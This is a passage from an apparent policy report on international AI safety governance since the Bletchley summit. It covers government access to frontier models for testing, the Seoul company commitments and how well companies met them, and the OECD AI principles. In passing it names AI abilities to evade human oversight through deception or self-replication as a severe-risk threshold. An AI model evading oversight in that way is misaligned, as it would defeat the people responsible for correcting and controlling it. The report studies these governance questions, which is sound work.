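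On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners, after American organisations had examined it but the UK AI Security Institute had not. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could have the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. OpenAI took a different approach that week. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model, which OpenAI itself rated as "critical" for cybersecurity.

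Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. The aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, presents these as the models at issue.

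The administration changed its mind within weeks. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give the institute early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. It was closer to six weeks if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

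None of this clearly breached the testing statement. The United States had recognised a role in evaluating models built in its own territory, and it insisted on evaluating them first. It had agreed to work with other governments only "as appropriate". The episode does conflict with the Chair's Summary, in which companies commit to letting the British institute test models before deployment, but no other government adopted that document.

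The American position has some merit. A model that finds security holes in widely used software is dangerous to share, and a government may reasonably want to repair its own systems first. But the British institute had already handled Mythos and Mythos 5. One more set of government testers probably added little risk, and a second team can find what the first one missed. The delay also had a downside, because models already on sale were spreading while the institute waited.

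The AI Security Institute can do some of its work without anyone's permission. It can download open-weight models once they are public, and it found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including in the United States, use its free testing software, Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to build on such strengths, for example by helping to set requirements for private testing firms, because it can no longer count on access to models before release. That seems a sensible precaution, but it would not replace early access, because testing a dangerous model after release is too late to prevent its release.

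At the end of November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that unless something changes, AI may improve faster than people's "ability to oversee and control" it. They called this highly uncertain. Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee. The directors also wrote that today's safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Sunak had complained in 2023 that only the companies tested new models, and three years later a prime minister could at least get this kind of warning from his own officials.

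### A network of institutes, and a change of remit

Other governments copied the British institute. Rachovitsa, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, counted seven more by late 2025, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. A year later Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted ten similar bodies abroad. Rachovitsa describes the British institute as the only well-resourced one, and only the American and Singaporean institutes had followed it in securing partnerships with leading developers.

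In 2024 the institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share resources and evaluate models together. This is one of the clearest cases of governments acting on the Declaration, in which they had resolved to support an international research network. The network also helps countries with no frontier developer, which might otherwise lack the staff and methods to test models. But joint exercises cannot give a member access to an unreleased model if the model's developer, or that developer's government, objects.

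The two largest members then dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and in June the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American body may since have been renamed again. In October 2026 the British institute listed among its partners a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which has the same initials apart from an extra S.

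Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, argues against the change. She says AI security means protecting systems and countries from hostile people, while AI safety covers the whole range of harm, including accidents and damage to individuals. The British institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" on its public pages and removed references to unequal outcomes. The technology secretary of the time questioned whether its staff should study bias, discrimination or freedom of expression. In the United States, CAISI's parent agency told outside scientists to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Officials there say they want to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Rachovitsa answers that a risk remains speculative until someone studies it, so an institute cannot demonstrate risks it has stopped studying.

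Britain's earlier statements support her argument. Its Chair's Summary described an institute "exploring all the risks, from social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. The testing statement also listed "significant societal harms" among the things governments should test for.

The case for the change is that expert testers are scarce and should work where government has an advantage. A government has knowledge of weapons and cyber attacks that no university or charity can match, whereas many outsiders can study a biased hiring tool. Security can also mean more than protection against criminals. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote in 2025 that the risks might come "from the models themselves", and that Britain must not ignore them.

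The institute's later work goes beyond security risks, at least as most people would understand the phrase, so Rachovitsa overstated her case in writing that it now deals "only" with them. It has since published on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and its study of how chatbots persuade people appeared in *Science*. Its letter to Burnham was largely about oversight and control. Her criticism is stronger on discrimination and unequal treatment.

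The change also strained the network. The director of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". By late 2025 the other members had rejected a British and American proposal to rename the network, according to Rachovitsa, and the United States had not joined the second or third joint testing exercise, both of which Britain helped to lead.

### The International AI Safety Report

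All the countries at Bletchley, including China, backed a "State of the Science" report. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the writing group. The group was to assess existing research on what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses, and to identify what researchers should study next. The report became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in 2025 and 2026.

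About 100 experts worked on the 2025 edition. Thirty countries, including Britain, China and the United States, sent representatives to its advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. The British technology department provided operational support. Rachovitsa describes the process as carefully designed to build political as well as scientific agreement. Governments on the panel are not committed to the report's conclusions, but they will find it harder to dismiss the report as the work of a rival country.

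The 2025 edition sorts risks into three groups.

- **Malicious use** covers attacks with the help of AI, fake content that harms individuals, and the manipulation of public opinion.
- **Malfunctions** include unreliable answers, bias and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks** arise from wide use and include lost jobs, dependence on a few suppliers, environmental damage, and infringements of privacy and copyright.

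The report that the summit commissioned covers much more than the Declaration's plans for frontier AI. It includes bias, jobs and privacy, which campaigners at Bletchley accused the summit of neglecting. The British government supports this report, which treats bias as a safety risk, although the government's own institute has moved away from studying bias.

The report is probably the summit's most complete success. The governments had resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and experts now update a report that rival powers helped to advise on. The UN has since created its own scientific panel. It is harder to establish whether governments act on the findings. In the letter quoted above, Kyle cited the 2025 edition as a reason to take seriously the chance that models themselves become dangerous. This shows that a minister with a budget used the report, but it is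 weak evidence of wider influence because his own department had commissioned it. A law or licensing decision based on the report would be stronger evidence, ideally in a country that did not pay for it.

### The ideas left for later

The Chair's Summary lists eight topics that participants meant to take up at later summits, including some "more ambitious policies". Three would have changed companies' position the most.

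The first was to put voluntary commitments on "a legal or regulatory footing in due course". The EU has done this through its AI Act, but Britain, which recorded the idea, has not. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. Ritchie and colleagues noted in 2025 that the government had yet to act. The promise was still unfulfilled when Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and Ritchie urged him to keep it in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, arguing that the policy had once relied on guesses about future models but that Mythos had since provided the evidence.

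Burnham's government has so far taken a gentler approach. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with developers on good practice that might later inform formal standards, and says the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements". In the United States, Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety rules, but his AI task force announced in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents with their models.

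The second idea was that, in some circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe. The summary describes "gates" that a model would have to pass before deployment. Neither Britain nor the United States has adopted such a presumption. The nearest thing to a gate was the American export restriction of June 2026, which kept foreigners from using two models because of doubts about their safeguards. But the government had to raise the doubts, the developer did not have to prove anything, and the restriction on foreign access was not mainly meant to protect Americans.

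The institute's November letter also exposes a difficulty with the idea. If there is no reliable evidence that current techniques will work on much more capable systems, no developer could honestly pass the safety test with such a system. Supporters see this as the purpose of the presumption, while opponents say it turns the test into a ban. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an explicit ban in September 2026. His bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would make it illegal to build superintelligent AI in Britain. The government would also have to keep watch on systems that might lead to it, and limit them. It is a private member's bill, and few of those become law without the government's support.

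The third was for governments to test models earlier, including during training, and to find ways of forecasting what a model will be able to do. This has since become more urgent. The AI Security Institute wrote in October 2026 that risks now emerge during development itself, and that several of the practices used to manage them have not kept up with progress. Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so a dangerous system could be in use inside a company well before its release, and a rule about testing before deployment would not cover that use. Burnham has made independent verification of development one of his principles for an agreement he hopes to reach in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, but he has not yet said who would do the verifying or how they would get access.

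The summit reached less definite conclusions on the other five topics, most of which have led to research rather than rules. Participants disagreed about open-source models, which they thought might endanger safety but might also help innovation and transparency. The institute now measures how far open models trail closed ones. Governments can use this to estimate roughly how long they have before an ability becomes freely available, but it doesn't show them how to respond. The institute's research on persuasion and the International AI Safety Report's discussion of public opinion are both relevant to election interference.

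Governments have made less progress on two suggestions borrowed from engineering: limiting how often a model may fail or surprise its users, and requiring an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. They have not agreed an international standard on either. The last topic was how to spread the benefits of AI more evenly. At the summit itself, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa.

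## What later summits promised, and whether companies kept their word

After Bletchley, governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and the next summit is planned for Geneva in June 2027. Over that period, the number of endorsers has roughly tripled, while catastrophic risk has almost disappeared from the governments' main texts. The most specific promises about that risk came from companies, which agreed at Seoul to publish safety policies by a fixed date and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep within limits.

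| Summit | Main text | Who endorsed it | Notable absences | Severe or catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | China | Names two dangerous abilities |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | UK and US | Commends earlier work on safety, but names no catastrophic risk |
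| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 91 countries and organisations, including the UK, US and China | None of the three above | Apparently none |

### How catastrophic risk left the governments' texts

At Seoul, governments agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they named two such abilities: giving meaningful help to "non-state actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons, and being able "to evade human oversight", for instance through deception or self-replication. On the second, the Bletchley Declaration had only the vaguer phrase "unintended issues of control".

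The Seoul ministerial statement offers some evidence on whether including China weakened the Bletchley Declaration. China took part in the Seoul discussions but did not sign the statement. It also stayed out of a separate Seoul Declaration on safety, innovation and inclusivity, as Ritchie and colleagues note. Brazil and Ireland were missing from the ministerial statement too, but India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the three African countries from Bletchley all accepted its sharper wording. Because the signatories were still a diverse group, it is somewhat likelier that China's presence had softened the earlier text, though ministers had also had six more months to study the subject.

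The governments hoped to discuss proposals for thresholds in Paris, but the Paris statement contained none. France called its event the AI Action Summit, and the statement dealt mainly with access to AI, market concentration, jobs and energy use. Governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the companies' voluntary commitments.

Britain and the United States declined to sign for nearly opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The United States objected to regulation itself. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

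A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which makes few demands. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, a report by a civil society project on digital policy, describes it as voluntary and non-binding, with seven "Chakras", or pillars, such as skills, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science. A late draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". CADE's account of the adopted text mentions robust and secure systems, but not severe risks.

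The declaration favours wide adoption of AI and respects national sovereignty, which helps explain why the United States could accept it. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his New Delhi speech and urged other countries to build their own AI capabilities on American technology.

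Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. Britain said it stayed out in Paris because the text had too little on governance and national security, and that complaint applies at least as strongly to New Delhi. Either the British government no longer saw those gaps as a reason to stay out, or they had never been its only reason. Staying out in New Delhi would also have set Britain apart from both the United States and China, which staying out in Paris did not.

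Nolan reports 88 endorsements of the declaration, while CADE reports 91. Both totals count international organisations, such as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, as well as countries. The most likely explanation for the gap is that three more endorsed the text after the first announcement, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration.

In New Delhi, companies promised to publish anonymised findings about how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Both promises are worthwhile, and the first is easy to check because it calls for a publication, but neither concerns severe risk. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, complained that people had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever",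 but that neither subject appeared in the official outcome.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. They included the leading American developers, Mistral in France, Zhipu AI in China, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung in South Korea. Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) joined later, bringing the total to twenty. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the last additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

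AGORA's database of AI policies reproduces the text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has eight numbered paragraphs, and four of its promises matter most.

| Subject | What each company promised | What it left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | To set levels at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, explain them with examples, and check whether its models have crossed them | Where to set the levels |
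| Halting | To continue with a model only if the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | Whether its safeguards are good enough |
| Publication | To publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit | Which sensitive details to withhold |
| Outside involvement | To explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others help assess the risks | Whether to involve anyone, and when to explain |

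These promises are much more exact than anything the governments accepted at Bletchley. The companies agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But each company chooses its own thresholds, and could set them so high that the promise to halt would never apply. Under the text, companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but none of these advisers has a veto.

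Two other provisions loosen the commitments. The first limits them to frontier models, defined almost as in the Bletchley Declaration. The second lets companies change their approach to all eight paragraphs because the science is still developing, provided they announce the changes publicly and give reasons.

### Who published a policy, and what was in it

The promise to publish was the easiest to check because it had a deadline. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signatories nine days after the Paris summit opened. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled all the components of the commitments. The group also found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

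More companies published policies later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed such policies in 2023. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that broke the promise, which matches METR's figure if IBM and Samsung count as failures. They probably should, since the promise was to publish a framework "focused on severe risks".

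The Seoul deadline probably led some companies to write safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs before the summit, so it could have prompted at most nine of the twelve. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its November update, found that companies had announced more than half of the policies in 2025, the year they were due. Some of those companies might have written one anyway, as customers and regulators began to ask for them.

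METR also recorded which elements each policy contained, though it did not assess their quality. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development, while Nvidia had the reverse and set no capability thresholds. Only six companies had all three elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. So by the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the signatories had published a policy that covered the core of what they had promised.

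In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management, also tried to judge quality. They scored each of the twelve policies from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and decides who is in charge. One researcher first scored three of these areas, another scored the fourth, and two others reviewed all the scores.

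Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider", which most companies used for important steps like pausing development.

The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and go well beyond the Seoul text, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its commitments. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore came from not adopting practices that at least one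 competitor already used.

### What the grades rest on

All these assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a careful firm with a thin document scores lower than one that publishes a good document and ignores it. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI as an example of the latter. It released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model, although its own policy committed it to sharing evaluation results. The draft of that policy had contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests in July 2025. The final version, published the following month, left them out.

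The earlier pledges that companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 had the same problem. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues split eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each of 16 companies up to the end of 2024. Scores averaged 54% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% on this, and eleven scored zero. Some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe, and some hardly develop models at all. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no arrangements for monitoring and did not require companies to report their progress.

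The main assessment of 2026 is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud received a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

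According to the index's page on Seoul, seven of the nine companies had signed, and five of those had published a framework. The other two, Mistral and Z.ai, still had not published one almost 16 months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. The institute also reported how far each company had put its framework into practice, but it based its finding for Anthropic on the company's own survey answers.

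The overall grades depend more on opinion than the Seoul findings do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

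Mistral may have a point about the grading, but that does not excuse the missing framework. The Seoul text has no exemption for open models. If anything, a developer that cannot withdraw a model after release has more reason to explain beforehand which risks it would refuse to take. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, so it may have one that it hasn't published.

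The policies have since gained some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law therefore gives companies a reason both to keep their promises and to promise less.

### The promise to stop

The most demanding Seoul commitment was to halt development or deployment if a company could not bring the risks below its own threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company with the best grades, dropped its pledge to stop training any model that reached a certain capability level unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Its new policy allows more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s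 RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update so far.

Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to build on what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. An executive was blunter in an interview quoted by Semafor, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies now made their conduct depend on what competitors did.

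Whether this broke the Seoul commitments is debatable. The promise to halt has no exception for competition, so on its plain words a company breaches it by continuing past its threshold because a rival has done so. But the signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why, and Anthropic did explain. Read generously, that clause lets a company decide not to stop as long as it gives notice first. A narrower reading is better, because the clause refers to the changing state of the science, and commercial rivalry is not a scientific development. However, nobody has been appointed to interpret the text, so each company can choose the reading that suits it.

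The companies' argument has some merit. If the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, a less careful one may release an equally dangerous model a few months later. But competition was just as obvious in May 2024, when the companies made the promise. Sixteen rivals made it together to reduce competitive pressure, and this would have worked better if DeepSeek and Alibaba had also signed.

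By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. None of the companies defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it could end. At Seoul, each had promised to stop by itself, but according to the Future of Life Institute, the later statements all depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that others can verify.

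### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a breach concerns Google. On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixty parliamentarians had signed by then, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, from more than ten parties. Only 14 of them are members of the House of Commons, and the rest sit in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

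Google made the model publicly available on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. About three weeks later it published a six-page model card, which one governance expert called "meager", and a longer report appeared in late June. Google at first would not confirm to journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. The campaigners rejected the label "experimental" as an excuse, because anyone on the internet could use the model.

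Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone them too.

The complaint is strongest on outside testing. The letter relies on paragraph VIII, under which companies explain how governments and others take part in assessing their models. Google did not do so for five months, and then gave a reporter a single sentence that left the other testers unnamed. The complaint about the late report has less support in the wording. Companies promised to *assess* a model before deploying it and to report publicly on its capabilities and limitations, but they set no date for that report. Google followed the commitment poorly, though it could still be argued that it did not break it. The letter's requests include a definition of deployment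 and a fixed timetable for publishing safety reports, which would make clear when a report is due.

Other companies have avoided disclosure in different ways. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because some of OpenAI's other models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul definition of frontier AI has the same moving standard as Bletchley's, so a developer can take a widely used model outside the commitments by releasing a better one.

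The British government had announced the commitments jointly with South Korea, so it was the obvious body to judge whether companies had kept them. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked what assessment ministers had made of Google's compliance. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", and that the AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with the major developers. She also welcomed Google's latest framework. Her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), did not say whether Google had complied. Campaigners, journalists and researchers have publicly checked compliance instead, and they can embarrass companies but have no power to make them hand over documents.

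### The United Nations joins in

The summits were never open to every country, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies meant to be more inclusive. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular forum where governments and others discuss policy. The Assembly asked the panel for policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive" reports, and it gave neither body the power to investigate a company or rule on a government's conduct.

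The panel overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Bletchley, but has the advantage of being backed by the whole UN membership, including many governments that were not invited to the early summits. The Dialogue's first meeting was due in Geneva in July 2026. Axios reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told a UN conference on AI there that month that "we may be the last generation able to set the terms" for how humanity and machines coexist. His language was much stronger than what governments had accepted in New Delhi five months earlier, but he was speaking for himself.

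### The pledges of autumn 2026

On 29 September, companies made new voluntary promises by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

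These deadlines are the easiest part of any of the autumn pledges to check. Each company is due to have an auditor by the new year and could easily publish the auditor's name. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge, because the auditors are due to start a month before the standards exist, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer an undemanding one.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), from The Next Web, reports that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. It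 is less precise than the Seoul commitments, made two and a half years earlier. An outsider could show that a company had broken the promise on alerts only if an incident it had concealed became known. The promise on testing is almost impossible to break, for the same reason as the Bletchley promises qualified by "as appropriate".

On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The deadline makes the result easy to check in November 2027, but his call is only a request, so governments that ignore it break no promise. The Geneva summit, five months earlier, will be an early chance for governments to show whether they intend to meet the deadline.

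## The OECD Recommendation: shared principles with regular reporting

The promises from Bletchley and Seoul concern only the most capable models. The OECD's Recommendation on AI (OECD/LEGAL/0449) is older and much broader. It covers almost any AI system, from a bank's credit-scoring model to a chatbot, and applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society prepared the principles between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation in May 2019, and a month later the G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it. This gave the ideas some standing in countries outside the OECD, such as China and India, but welcoming the G20 principles did not make those countries adherents to the Recommendation.

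### Five principles and five recommendations

The principles are mainly for "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in the life of an AI system. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program and the company that wrote it are both AI actors. The hospital's patients are "stakeholders", a wider group that includes anyone the system affects.

| Principle | What should happen | Where it leaves room |
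|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Stakeholders pursue good outcomes for people and the planet, such as less inequality | No targets |
| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | AI actors respect rights, including privacy and labour rights, and build in safeguards such as human oversight | Safeguards need only suit the context and the state of the art |
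| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | AI actors tell people when they are dealing with AI, and give those it harms enough information to challenge the output | Plain explanations only "where feasible and useful" |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Systems work safely even under foreseeable misuse, and people can override, repair or retire a harmful one | Only "unreasonable" risks count |
| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risks at every stage | Depends on each actor's role and ability to act |

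An outsider could check whether a company follows a few of the OECD principles. For example, a company that passes its chatbot off as a human employee is plainly ignoring principle 1.3. It is much harder to imagine evidence that a company had failed to pursue good outcomes for the planet.

Principle 1.4 does not specify who must make sure that people can override a system, so a hospital and its supplier could each assume that the other had done it. Principle 1.5 helps a little by making AI actors accountable for the other principles according to their roles, but somebody still has to decide what those roles are.

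The five recommendations to governments mostly aim to help AI grow. Governments should "consider" long-term public investment in research, and should foster access to data, computing power and networks. They should also adapt their rules "as appropriate" to encourage innovation and competition, prepare people for changes at work, and cooperate internationally, for instance on technical standards. The recommendations address protection against harm mainly through the word "trustworthy", which refers back to the five principles. The recommendation on work is the firmest. Governments should "take steps" to ensure a fair transition for workers, such as training and social protection, so a government that did nothing would clearly fall short.

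### What counts as an AI system

The Recommendation's definition of an AI system is probably its most influential part. Three examples show how the definition works: a spreadsheet formula that adds 20% tax to a price, an expert system that suggests diagnoses by applying several hundred if-then rules written by doctors, and a chatbot built on a large language model.

| Phrase | Meaning | Formula | Expert system | Chatbot |
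|---|---|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | It runs on a machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | It has a goal, whether or not anyone has spelled it out | Yes: the price with tax | Yes: a likely diagnosis | Yes, and partly implicit, because training shapes it |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | It works out for itself how to get from input to answer | No: the author supplied the whole method | Probably | Yes |
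| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Examples of outputs, not a closed list | Arguably | Yes: a recommendation | Yes: content |
| "influence physical or virtual environments" | The output can change something in the world or on a computer | Yes: a shop charges the price | Yes: a doctor may act on it | Yes |

The final sentence adds that AI systems differ in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment, but sets no minimum for either.

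Whether a system counts as AI depends almost entirely on the word "infers". The tax formula is not AI, because the person who typed it specified the whole calculation. But the same spreadsheet program can fit a line to three years of sales figures and forecast next month's. The user chooses the kind of line, and the program finds the slope from the data and makes the prediction. That seems to count as inference on the plain words of the definition, in which case many accountants would be AI actors.

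The expert system is also a borderline case. It draws conclusions by chaining rules together, which logicians call inference. A sceptic could reply that it infers only the diagnosis and not *how* to reach one, because doctors supplied the rules for that. The final sentence of the definition favours including it, since a system that never learns after deployment may just have the lowest level of adaptiveness.

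Borderline cases of what counts as an AI system matter little under the Recommendation, because it has no penalty for misclassifying them. They matter more under the EU's AI Act, which attaches legal duties to a definition drawn from the OECD's. Unlike the Bletchley definition of frontier AI, the OECD definition has no threshold of ability, so it does not shift whenever a company releases a better model.

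### What changed in 2023 and 2024

The OECD Council updated the definition on 8 November 2023, a week after the Bletchley summit, though the responsible committee had approved the draft in mid-October. The main purpose was to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. An essay or a picture is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, so the Council added "content" to the list of outputs. It also clarified that objectives may be implicit, that input may come from people or machines, and that some systems keep changing after deployment, and it replaced "real" with "physical" as the opposite of "virtual".

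The revisions of 3 May 2024 changed the principles themselves. The OECD (2024) had explained why in a report to ministers on how governments were implementing the Recommendation.

| Subject | Text of 2019 | Text since May 2024 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful systems | No specific provision for shutting them down | People can override, repair or retire them safely | Fear of losing control of AI |
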